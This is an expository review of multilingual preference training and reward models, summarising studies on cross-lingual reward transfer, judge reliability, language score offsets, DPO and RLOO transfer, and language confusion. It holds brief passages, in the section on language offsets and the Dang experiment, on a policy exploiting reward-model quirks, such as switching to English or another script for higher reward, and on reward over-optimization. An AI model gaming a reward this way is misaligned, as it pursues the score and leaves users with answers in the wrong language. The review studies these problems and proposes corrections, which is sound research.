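A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is the amount of data. The English reward model was trained on 14,031 ratings, and the others on between 7,679 and 8,741. The English model beat the native reward model in all five other languages, and no foreign reward model beat it in English. Excluding English as both source and target, foreign reward models average 59.6% and native ones 59.3%. This supports the claim that foreign reward models are about as good as native ones, but gives little support to the claim that they are better. The amount of data doesn't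 explain the whole pattern, though, because the other source languages don't rank in order of their number of ratings.

Native reward models predicted the human ratings in their language with 70.2% accuracy on average, compared with 66.7% for foreign ones, yet using them did not lead to better summaries. Perhaps some of the extra accuracy came from quirks of each language's dataset that have little to do with quality. A direct test would train every reward model on the same number of ratings and then increase n well beyond 64. If so, win rates should start to fall at a smaller n with native reward models than with foreign ones.

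### English data against translated copies of it

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached a stronger conclusion in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, calling English a lingua franca for reward models. They compared reward models trained on 86,000 English preference pairs with ones trained in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They tested the models on RewardBench, an English benchmark that they translated into the other four languages. In each item, a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

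| Accuracy (%) in the target language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in the target language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in English | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in the target language | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English reward models scored highest in every row of the table. Hong and colleagues put the average advantage at 3 to 4 points, though the table gives 4.8 for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen.

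But the Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese training data were machine translations of the same 86,000 English pairs, so no Korean speaker, for example, chose between two Korean answers. The experiment therefore compares English data with translations of it, and it can't show whether English preferences are a better guide than the preferences of people who speak the target language. Wu and colleagues had ratings from native speakers, and in their experiment the two were about equally good guides.

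The breakdown by task also suggests that translation errors explain some of the English-trained models' advantage. Much of that advantage comes from RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of programming and math problems. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama was 26.7 points more accurate in this category than the Llama trained on translated Chinese. Machine translation can easily break code or a formula, and the English reward models were trained on intact ones. Without the reasoning category, the average advantage shrinks to 1.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. On ordinary Chinese chat, the Llama reward model trained on translated Chinese did better, scoring 68.7%, while the English-trained one scored 54.7%, barely better than guessing.

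Hong and colleagues have a different explanation. They gave the reward models the same text in five languages and compared the internal representations, the lists of numbers a model converts text into. Training on English changed these representations least, while training on Korean made them most alike across the five languages, which may erase distinctions the base model had learned. The Korean result could be a real effect of the language or a result of errors in the translated Korean data.

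They also tested the English reward models in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs. With the English reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. The English reward model did better than the one trained on translations in every language except Chinese, where they tied. A language model judged these comparisons.

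If a developer has only English preference pairs, translating them before training a reward model is probably not worth the effort, provided the base model performs well in the target language.

### M-RewardBench

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH*, a separate, larger translation of RewardBench with 2,869 items in each of 23 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They used Google Translate, then removed items that had translation errors or made sense only in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon". The benchmark includes neither Swahili nor any other sub-Saharan African language.

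The label for each item comes from the English original. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample to check that the labels still held after translation. They agreed with the labels on 80% to 87% of items at first, and on 94% to 98% after the team refined the data. Most of the early disagreements involved safety, where the native speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team discussed these cases with them, so the later figures partly reflect a shared understanding of what the test was meant to measure.

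Gureja and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model: ordinary trained reward models, language models prompted to act as judges, and the implicit rewards of policies trained with DPO. Accuracy in other languages was about 3 points lower than in English for the prompted judges, and more than 8 points lower for the other two kinds. The table shows how this varied by task for five of the ten best models.

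| Change in accuracy from English (points) | Kind | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted judge | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Trained reward model | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO policy | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

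Across the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points in chat, difficult chat and safety, but only about 2 in reasoning, perhaps because code and math look much the same in any language. The drop in ordinary chat comes almost entirely from the three models in the table that are not prompted judges, since all seven prompted judges lost less than 3 points there. Many of those judges are much larger than the trained reward models, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because Gemma 2 has only 9 billion parameters and lost almost nothing in chat.

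This matters for RLHF because PPO and GRPO usually rely on a trained reward model, which is fast enough to score many answers. So the kind of model that developers most often use in training seems to transfer less well between languages than the kind researchers use to evaluate the result.

An average over 23 languages can also hide large differences between them. Tülu 2.5 13B, a trained reward model, scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French.

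Some of the gap between English and other languages comes from the quality of the test's translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker translation system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, fell from 83.5% to 81.2%. Human translations might narrow the gap further, but the team did not test this.

One part of M-RewardBench avoids translated labels. Human translators scored its 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese. GPT-4o picked the better translation 82.5% of the time, but only 61% to 80% of the time when the two were close in quality.

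*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the prompted judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat M-RewardBench's original baselines. But a model that scores well on translated items may still predict native speakers' preferences poorly, as even strong reward models did in Alibaba's Chinese test.

### Languages with very little text

Wu et al., Hong et al. and Gureja et al. worked mainly with languages that have a lot of digital text. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh et al., 2025) covers low-resource languages of India, including Bodo and Santali.

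Researchers translated a request for help with hotwiring a car, along with a safe and an unsafe answer, into Hindi and Bodo. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the safe answer clearly higher in English and higher in Hindi. In Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one. Over many answers, the scores for safe and unsafe ones formed two distinct groups in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo. Training a Bodo assistant against this reward model could make the assistant less safe.

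Ghosal and colleagues made reward models more accurate in low-resource languages without retraining them. Their method places a few labelled examples from a related language with more data, such as Hindi, before the answer to be scored. They train a separate model to choose the examples that best help the reward model distinguish good answers from bad ones. Accuracy rose by 12.8 points in Bodo with one reward model and by 24.2 points in Santali with another. The test data was translated from English preference data, so it measures whether the reward model can process Bodo, but not whether its scores reflect what Bodo speakers prefer.

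These results suggest that transfer depends mostly on how well the base model knows both languages. Swahili probably falls between Hindi and Bodo, but a developer would have to test this.

### How reliable are multilingual AI judges?

The same question arises for prompted judges, which are used to label preference data and to compute many of the win rates in this field. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models correct answers to the same questions in up to 25 languages and asked whether each answer was correct. They treated each language as a rater and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, which averaged only about 0.3. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

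A low kappa can make the disagreement look larger than it is, because chance agreement is already very high when nearly every verdict is the same. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would agree by chance on about 95.4% of answers, so the kappa implies that they agreed on about 96%. The disagreement is more serious in math, where GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24. By the same calculation, its verdicts in two languages differed on about one answer in five.

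*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on a professional translation of MMLU in several languages, Swahili among them. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer in the same language. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did little better than guessing. The gap was smaller in math and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business, which are probably closer to advice to a parent.

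Even between English and Chinese, judges are not fully consistent. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used a language model to translate 419 pairs of answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction objectively better than the other. Four recent judges changed their verdict on 10.7% to 14.4% of the comparisons, and all four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. Some verdicts may have changed because the translation altered an answer's quality, but changes remained common after Yin removed 19 suspicious items.

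Researchers often fail to check their judges in each language separately. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how papers establish that a judge is reliable. One paper's only figure for agreement with people came from an English benchmark. In another, the judge's grades correlated with experts' grades at 0.948, but the researchers had pooled two languages, which might hide a weakness in one of them.

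### When one language gets higher scores than another

Almost all the tests above compare two answers in the same language, so they can't detect an offset, meaning a fixed number of points that a reward model adds to every answer in a particular language.

In an invented example, a parent asks about a child's fever in Swahili, and the policy samples three answers. The first gives good advice in Swahili and deserves a score of 2.0. The second is in Swahili but vague, and deserves 1.6. The third is the same vague answer in English. The reward model judges quality perfectly but adds 0.7 to anything in English.

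The good Swahili answer beats the vague one by 2.0 to 1.6. If both were in English, the good one would win by 2.7 to 2.3. The difference is 0.4 either way because the 0.7 added for English cancels, so a benchmark that compares answers within either language would show no errors. But the vague answer in English scores 1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3, which beats the good Swahili answer's 2.0.

Best-of-n would therefore show the parent the vague answer in English. RLOO would give the English answer an advantage of 0.5, the good Swahili answer 0.05 and the vague Swahili answer −0.55, so training would mostly teach the policy to reply to Swahili speakers in English. The KL penalty limits this but does not prevent it. With β at 0.1, the training objective is highest when the ratio of the English answer's probability to the good Swahili answer's is about 20 times what it was under the SFT model (e^(0.3/0.1) ≈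 20).

Real reward models do have offsets, but the best measurement found them in the opposite direction. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four trained reward models and four prompted judges score the items of RewardBench and M-RewardBench. (Most of the translations came from Google Translate, although the paper describes them as the work of professional translators.) The trained reward models gave English the lowest scores on average and gave Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew some of the highest. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between amount of text and score. Among the prompted judges, the highest- and lowest-scored languages differed by about half a point on a five-point scale.

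A reward model can rank answers accurately in two languages and still give much higher scores in one of them. One Skywork reward model ranked 93% of the English pairs correctly and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. When Zhou and colleagues set a single passing score for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one case, the worse answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

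If reward models give generous scores to answers in low-resource languages, the main risk of a fixed safety threshold like the one Meta used for LLaMA-2-Chat is likely to be passing harmful answers as safe rather than flagging harmless ones.

The cause is unclear. Zhou and colleagues found that scores were higher in languages where the base model was worse at predicting the text, so uncertainty may raise scores. But language still affected scores after they accounted for this uncertainty. And within a single language, chat texts that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty raised them.

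Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could raise its reward by answering in a different language from the prompt. They do not test this directly, because they translated each prompt together with its answers. A reward model might score a Hindi answer to a Hindi question generously but still penalize a Hindi answer to an English question.

Two of the studies of prompted judges come closer, since they compare answers in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, most judges leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse 32B almost always favored the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favored the answer in the language of the question. Yin paired a good English answer with its Chinese translation. The four judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more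 often. The direction of an offset evidently depends on the judge and the setting, so a developer has to measure it.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from a training run that used GRPO to train a model for English and eight Indian languages. When the model answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indian scripts, the answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of these rewards came from automatic checks on tasks such as producing structured data, not from a learned reward model, and the answers may have differed in quality as well as script. Still, the policy could earn more reward by moving away from Indian scripts. In a separate attempt, the team trained only on Indian-language data with a reward for Indian languages, and the model began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts too.

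A developer can reduce an offset by subtracting each language's average score, measured on parallel answers. In the example, taking 0.7 off every English score would put the good Swahili answer back in first place. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of correction closed 61% of the gap in pass rates between languages. It could not close the whole gap because scores also vary more widely in some languages than in others. The correction also requires language-identification software, which often fails on mixed text. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, the software labelled 44% of the texts as English.

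Another approach is to reward the right language directly. Raj and colleagues added up to 0.3 to the reward, depending on the share of words in the requested script. In the fever example, a bonus of 0.3 would only raise the good Swahili answer to 2.3, level with the English one. Their model became better at following instructions in Indian languages, but on one translated test the share of its output in the requested script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. They had changed the training tasks and several other settings at the same time, so the bonus may have helped but been too small.

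## Does preference training in a few languages improve the rest?

Preference training in a few languages improves an assistant's answers in others, at least in languages the model already handles well. The best evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, who trained the same model on preferences in English alone, in five languages, or in 23. Training on English alone improved answers in the other languages a little. Training on five languages improved answers in the remaining 18 much more, but only with an online algorithm.

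### How Dang and colleagues made their preference pairs

The experiment started from Aya 23 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Canadian company Cohere. Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned it in 23 languages but had given it no preference training, which makes it a good starting point for measuring what that stage adds.

Swahili is not among the 23 languages, so suppose that the parent asks about the child's fever in Turkish. A preference pair for such a question would come about as follows:

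1. The translation system NLLB translates the prompt from English into Turkish. The prompts were about 50,000 real requests from ShareGPT.
2. Cohere's Command model, which is mainly good at English, answers the English prompt, and machine translation turns its answer into Turkish.
3. Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for multilingual use, answers the Turkish prompt directly in Turkish.
4. Cohere's reward model scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer.

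This gives two different answers to each prompt, whereas translating an English pair would repeat the same two answers in every language. No person compared any of the answers.

The team made four training sets. Three had 50,000 prompts each: one in English only, one with 10,000 prompts in each of English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, and one with about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages. The fourth had 10,000 prompts in every language, or 230,000 in all.

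The team used each set for both DPO and RLOO. For RLOO, they used only the prompts. Aya wrote two new answers to a prompt at a time, and the same reward model scored them.

### Why a win rate of 46% can be an improvement

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original Aya's on 200 prompts per language. After RLOO training in English only, the trained model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages, lost about 39% and tied the rest. With that many ties, the break-even win rate is about 43%, so the net gain (wins minus losses) is more useful than the win rate alone.

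The table shows the results in languages that were absent from the preference training.

| Training languages | Method | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9 | 40.9 | 2.0 |
| English | RLOO | 46.3 | 39.3 | 7.3 |
| Five | DPO | 43.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| Five | RLOO | 54.9 | 35.5 | 19.4 |

(The second row contains a small inconsistency, since 46.3 minus 39.3 is 7.0. The paper's averages over all 23 languages fit 7.3 better.)

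With 200 prompts per language, chance could move these averages by about 3 points either way, and probably by more, because every language uses translations of the same prompts. DPO's gain of 2.0 points from English is too small to be sure of, but RLOO's gains are well outside that range. Dang and colleagues write in their summary that RLOO's win rate in unseen languages was up to 8.3 points higher than DPO's, but the difference in their table is 11.6 points.

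The next table covers all 23 languages, including those in the training data, and shows English separately. Each cell gives wins and losses, with the net gain in brackets.

| Training data | DPO, 23 languages | RLOO, 23 languages | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 43.3 / 40.6 (+2.7) | 46.4 / 38.9 (+7.5) | 52.0 / 33.5 (+18.5) | 47.5 / 38.5 (+9.0) |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 43.8 / 39.1 (+4.7) | 54.4 / 35.8 (+18.6) | 50.5 / 28.5 (+22.0) | 55.5 / 30.5 (+25.0) |
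| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0 / 37.1 (+9.9) | 54.0 / 38.0 (+16.0) | 44.5 / 36.5 (+8.0) | 53.0 / 37.0 (+16.0) |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2 / 39.0 (+11.2) | 53.4 / 37.0 (+16.4) | 57.5 / 31.0 (+26.5) | 53.0 / 35.0 (+18.0) |

With RLOO, training on 23 languages instead of five brought no further improvement on these prompts. The two tables together also imply that the five training languages gained about 16 points on average, slightly less than the 18 languages outside the training data. Training in languages such as German and Turkish apparently helped just as much in untrained languages such as Greek and Japanese.

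Training on more languages did, however, help with summarizing news articles. RLOO's net gain across 15 languages rose from 22.2 points with English to 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with 23.

Some failures are not visible in the averages. DPO on the largest dataset made the Spanish answers worse, with 39.5% wins and 50.0% losses, although Spanish was in the training data. RLOO on the same dataset improved all 23 languages, with gains ranging from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi.

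The "unseen" languages were absent only from preference training. Aya had already learned all 23 languages in pretraining and SFT, so the results don't show what would happen in a language outside that set, such as Swahili. Dang and colleagues also tried only one set of five training languages, so we can't tell whether the number of languages or the particular choice mattered. They describe the five as covering a range of scripts, but all of them use the Latin alphabet. The gains did transfer across scripts, since ten of the 18 other languages use a different one.

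English may not be the best single language to train on. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models with GRPO separately in each of eleven languages, and for two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese.

A later experiment with a different model also found positive transfer, but much less of it. In *CroCo*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on its own answers in seven European languages. Its scores rose by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish, none of which were in the preference data. These scores come from tests of abilities such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, which preference training usually changes little.

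The Copenhagen team also compared DPO on English prompts with DPO on translations of those prompts. EuroLLM gained an average of 0.4 points with the English prompts and 0.9 with the translated ones across six target languages. Italian accounts for the whole difference. In the other five languages, the English prompts did slightly better, with an average gain of 0.6 points compared with 0.3.

### Is the model only learning to avoid translationese?

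In Dang and colleagues' data, the reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse one 91% of the time. DPO could therefore have fit most of the pairs just by learning to avoid translationese. Dang and colleagues intended this, and users would benefit, but more natural Turkish doesn't make advice about a fever any sounder. Command R+ may also have given better advice than Command, but the pairs can't separate the effect of better advice from that of more natural language.

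The English pairs contain no translations, so a model trained only on them couldn't have learned from them to avoid translationese. DPO's 9.9-point gain from training on 23 languages is therefore harder to interpret than its 2.7-point gain from training on English alone.

RLOO did not train Aya on the translated answers, so Aya could have learned to avoid translationese only if the reward model gave its own answers lower scores when they sounded translated. The large gain from training on five languages with RLOO is therefore better evidence that broader habits transfer.

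The 91% figure also weakens the evidence that the reward model works across languages. Dang and colleagues report that it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of pairs, averaged over 23 languages, but they measured this on answers from the same two models, Command and Command R+. If both judges preferred Command R+ 91% of the time and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on about 84% of pairs.

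GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge in the final evaluation, and its reliability varies between languages. It was instructed to prefer answers that were in the right language, addressed the request, made sense and read fluently. Most of the 200 prompts were machine translations from English, though professionals had corrected them in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The test's makers also left out prompts that referred to particular cultures or places, so the test can't show whether the advice suits a family in Turkey.

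Judges of this kind also tend to favor long answers. The original Aya's outputs averaged 138 tokens, compared with 171 for the best RLOO model and 234 for the best DPO model. Length may have inflated both models' gains, but it can't explain why RLOO did better than DPO.

### Online and offline training across languages

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, RLOO's answers won 51.4% of the time and lost 38.8% against DPO's after training on five languages, averaged over the 23 languages. After training on English only, RLOO still led by 44.2% to 40.3% across all languages but lost to DPO in English by 46.5% to 37.5%, so its overall lead came from the languages not used in training.

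A plausible reason is that RLOO trained on Aya's own answers, while DPO here trained on answers from two other models. The comparison therefore changes both the algorithm and the source of the answers. Dang and colleagues did not test DPO on answers that Aya had written beforehand.

*CroCo* gives some idea of how much the source of the answers matters. For each prompt, the Copenhagen team sampled 64 answers from EuroLLM and scored them with a reward model trained on English preferences. They used the best answer as the chosen one. The rejected one scored about two standard deviations below the average, which earlier work in English had found better than using the worst answer. When they replaced EuroLLM's answers with another model's, EuroLLM's average gain across seven languages fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2. The drop fits the explanation, but both gains are tiny.

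The same team found no benefit from running DPO online. In Danish, the only language they tried, offline DPO raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. This doesn't really contradict Dang and colleagues, because the Danish test mostly measured knowledge and comprehension. On multilingual MMLU, a similar test, Aya's average went from 48.2% to 48.0% after RLOO, even though GPT-4 Turbo clearly preferred the RLOO-trained model's written answers.

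In the largest RLOO run, the model got much worse after training on half of the 230,000 prompts. The results in the table come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they don't show this decline. Dang and colleagues suspect reward over-optimization and suggest that more languages and prompts gave the policy more weaknesses to exploit.

The amount of training could also explain it. Half of 230,000 prompts is 115,000, while the smaller runs went through 50,000 prompts twice, or 100,000 in total, so they may have ended before the same decline began. Training for longer on the smaller 23-language dataset would help distinguish the two explanations.

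### Do languages interfere with one another?

Training on several languages at once can cause negative interference, where learning from one language makes the model worse in another. Dang and colleagues see signs of this in DPO's English results, where the win rate was 52.0% after training on English alone, 50.5% with five languages and 44.5% with 23.

The losses make this pattern less clear. English losses also fell with five languages, so the net gain rose from 18.5 to 22.0 points, then dropped to 8.0 with 23 languages. The amount of English data shrank as languages were added, from 50,000 prompts to 10,000 and then to about 2,200. English results may have worsened because there was less English data, whether or not the other languages interfered.

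The largest dataset had 10,000 English prompts, as many as the five-language set, but combined them with 22 other languages instead of four. DPO training on it produced a net gain of 26.5 points in English, the highest of all the DPO runs. We would expect a smaller gain if the additional languages interfered badly with English. But each run's English result is based on only 200 prompts, so even a ten-point difference between two runs could be due to chance.

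*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to try to detect interference directly and remove the preference pairs that cause it. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, that specifies which small changes would alter the loss fastest. Two languages conflict if the dot product of their gradients is negative, which means that the gradients point in partly opposite directions and a step that helps one language harms the other.

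The method, also called CONGRAD, works in rounds:

1. During a round of DPO, it keeps a running average of the gradients for each language.
2. If the average g for one language conflicts with the average G for another, it removes the conflicting part: g becomes g − (g·G / ‖G‖²) G.
3. It adds up the corrected gradients of all the languages to get a common direction.
4. In the next round, it computes a gradient for each new preference pair and keeps the half that point most nearly in the common direction.

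In an invented example, a model has only two parameters. The English gradient is (1, 0) and the Turkish one is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The correction changes the English gradient to (0.8, 0.4), which no longer opposes the Turkish one, and the Turkish gradient to (0, 2). The common direction is their sum, (0.8, 2.4). A new pair with gradient (1, 1) points in much the same direction as this sum, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, and would probably be kept. A pair with gradient (1, −1) has a similarity of −0.45 and would probably be dropped.

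Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with 1,000 prompts, 100 in each of ten languages. Each model wrote four answers to every prompt and scored them itself, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. For comparison, the team trained a separate model for each language on all 1,000 prompts in that language. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o, for the best of five rounds.

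| Average win rate over ten languages (%) | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each language | 66.1 | 49.1 |
| All languages together, no filter | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Random half of the pairs | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Half with the largest gap in reward | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| CONGRAD | 72.6 | 68.6 |

CONGRAD improved on unfiltered training by 6 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. But a much simpler filter, which keeps the pairs where the model scored its two answers most differently, came within 2 points of CONGRAD for both models. That filter ignores conflicts between languages, so most of CONGRAD's gain may come from discarding unreliable pairs. However, in one round, only about 54% of the pairs that one filter kept were also kept by the other, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two filters.

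The first two rows show little sign of interference overall. Training on all ten languages together worked at least as well as training a separate model for each, even with a tenth of the prompts per language. But with joint training instead of separate training, Llama's win rate fell from 71.2% to 64.6% in Chinese and from 71.3% to 64.0% in Arabic, while it rose from 52.5% to 61.8% in Italian. CONGRAD brought the Chinese win rate up to 75.4% but raised the Arabic one by less than a point.

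Li and colleagues also tested Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were not in their training data. Llama's average win rate in these three languages was 66.8% without a filter and 72.6% with the CONGRAD filter, almost identical to its results in the ten training languages. This supports Dang and colleagues' main finding using different base models and a different way of making preference pairs, although both teams used a GPT-4 model as the judge and drew on the same evaluation suite.

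### Answering in the wrong language

An assistant that answers a Korean speaker in English may be of no use to them, even if its advice is excellent. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call answering in the wrong language "language confusion" and measure how often it happens in 15 languages. They split each answer into lines and run language-identification software on each line. An answer passes only if every line is in the right language.

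The largest LLaMA-2-Chat passed 48.3% of the time on average when users simply wrote in their own language. Its pass rate was 95.7% in Spanish, 87.7% in French, 59.0% in German, 10.5% in Chinese, 0.3% in Arabic and 0% in Korean. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 99.3%.

LLaMA-2-Chat's failure to reply in the user's language came from its post-training. Across Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the pretrained Llama 2 model replied in the right language 98.5% of the time, while the chat version did so 6.0% of the time. Meta's annotators compared answers mostly in English, so the reward models would have had little chance to learn that replying to a Korean question in English is a mistake. Llama 3 had the same problem, averaging 46.0%, but Llama 3.1 reached 99.0%.

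To separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the pretrained version of Cohere's Command R in two ways. One used only English data, and the other used SFT data that was 10% multilingual and preference data that was 50% multilingual. The table shows the share of answers that passed. The word-level test checks for stray foreign words in answers that passed the line-level test, and the last column covers English prompts that ask for an answer in another language.

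| Pass rate (%) | Every line in the prompt's language | No stray foreign words | Every line in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Command R | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English SFT, then English preferences | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preferences | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

English SFT did more damage than English preference training, and a small share of multilingual SFT data almost eliminated whole lines in the wrong language. Preference training added stray words even when half of the preference data was multilingual, but it made the model better at following an explicit instruction such as "Reply in French".

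Stray words tend to appear where the model has several plausible ways to continue. In a sample of 15 Chinese answers, Command R had an average of 3.6 candidate words where it switched into English and 1.6 elsewhere. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 makes the choice less random, and this raised the word-level pass rate from 86.5% to 96.3% in six languages with non-Latin scripts.

If training in English makes a model reply in English more often, a judge in a transfer experiment who looks only at the advice may miss the harm. Dang and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to prefer answers in the right language, which should have counted against such replies, but they don't report how often Aya replied in the wrong language.

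### Aya Expanse and Command A

Cohere used multilingual preference training in its later models. Aya Expanse, released in 2024 in versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, supports 23 languages. *Aya Expanse* (2024) attributes the models' performance to three techniques: multilingual preference training, data arbitrage (choosing training answers from several teacher models) and model merging (combining the parameters of several trained models into one).

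Cohere put Aya Expanse through offline preference training and then online training, according to *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study that used the model for speech translation.

Cohere told SiliconANGLE (2024) that extending preference training to many languages had greatly improved general performance and safety. On a multilingual test, an AI judge preferred Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model to Google's Gemma 2 9B in 60.4% of comparisons. The two models differ in far more than their preference training, so this result can't show how much preference training contributed.

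Cohere's Command A, a larger model for businesses, covers the same 23 languages as Aya 23. Its training, described in *Command A* (2025), relied much more on people than Dang and colleagues' experiment did. Multilingual annotators inside and outside Cohere produced data for both SFT and preference training. For complex tasks, they edited a model's answers or wrote their own.

Cohere also used best-of-n to make training data. Several specialized versions of the model answered each prompt, a reward model picked the best answer, and Cohere trained the next version on that answer. Human evaluators found that model-written answers could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets.

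The reward model was trained first on about 4 million lower-quality examples relabeled by other reward models, then on about 350,000 better examples labeled partly by people. Cohere's description of this data gives no breakdown by language, and the reports on GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat and the first Qwen also give none for their preference data.

*North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model with a DPO stage. Cohere extended the model's coverage to 14 more languages during post-training, all of them European, including Irish, Maltese and Icelandic.

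## Can English preferences be transferred without new human labels?

Developers can transfer English preferences to other languages without new human labels, at least according to AI judges. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 reuse existing preferences, and they clearly improved answers in languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Korean. In Swahili, answers got better or worse depending on the method and the base model. None of the four studies reports that native speakers checked the answers.

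### The implicit reward in a DPO-trained model

A model trained with DPO can double as a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the algorithm, starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best possible policy π* gives answer y to prompt x the probability

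π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

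The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer in a preference pair from the reward of the other. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly. After training, anyone who has both the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), for any answer.

Suppose β is 0.1. The DPO-trained model gives answer A a log-probability of −40, and the reference model gives it −46, so A scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Answer B has −52 under the trained model and −50 under the reference, so it scores −0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is 0.69.

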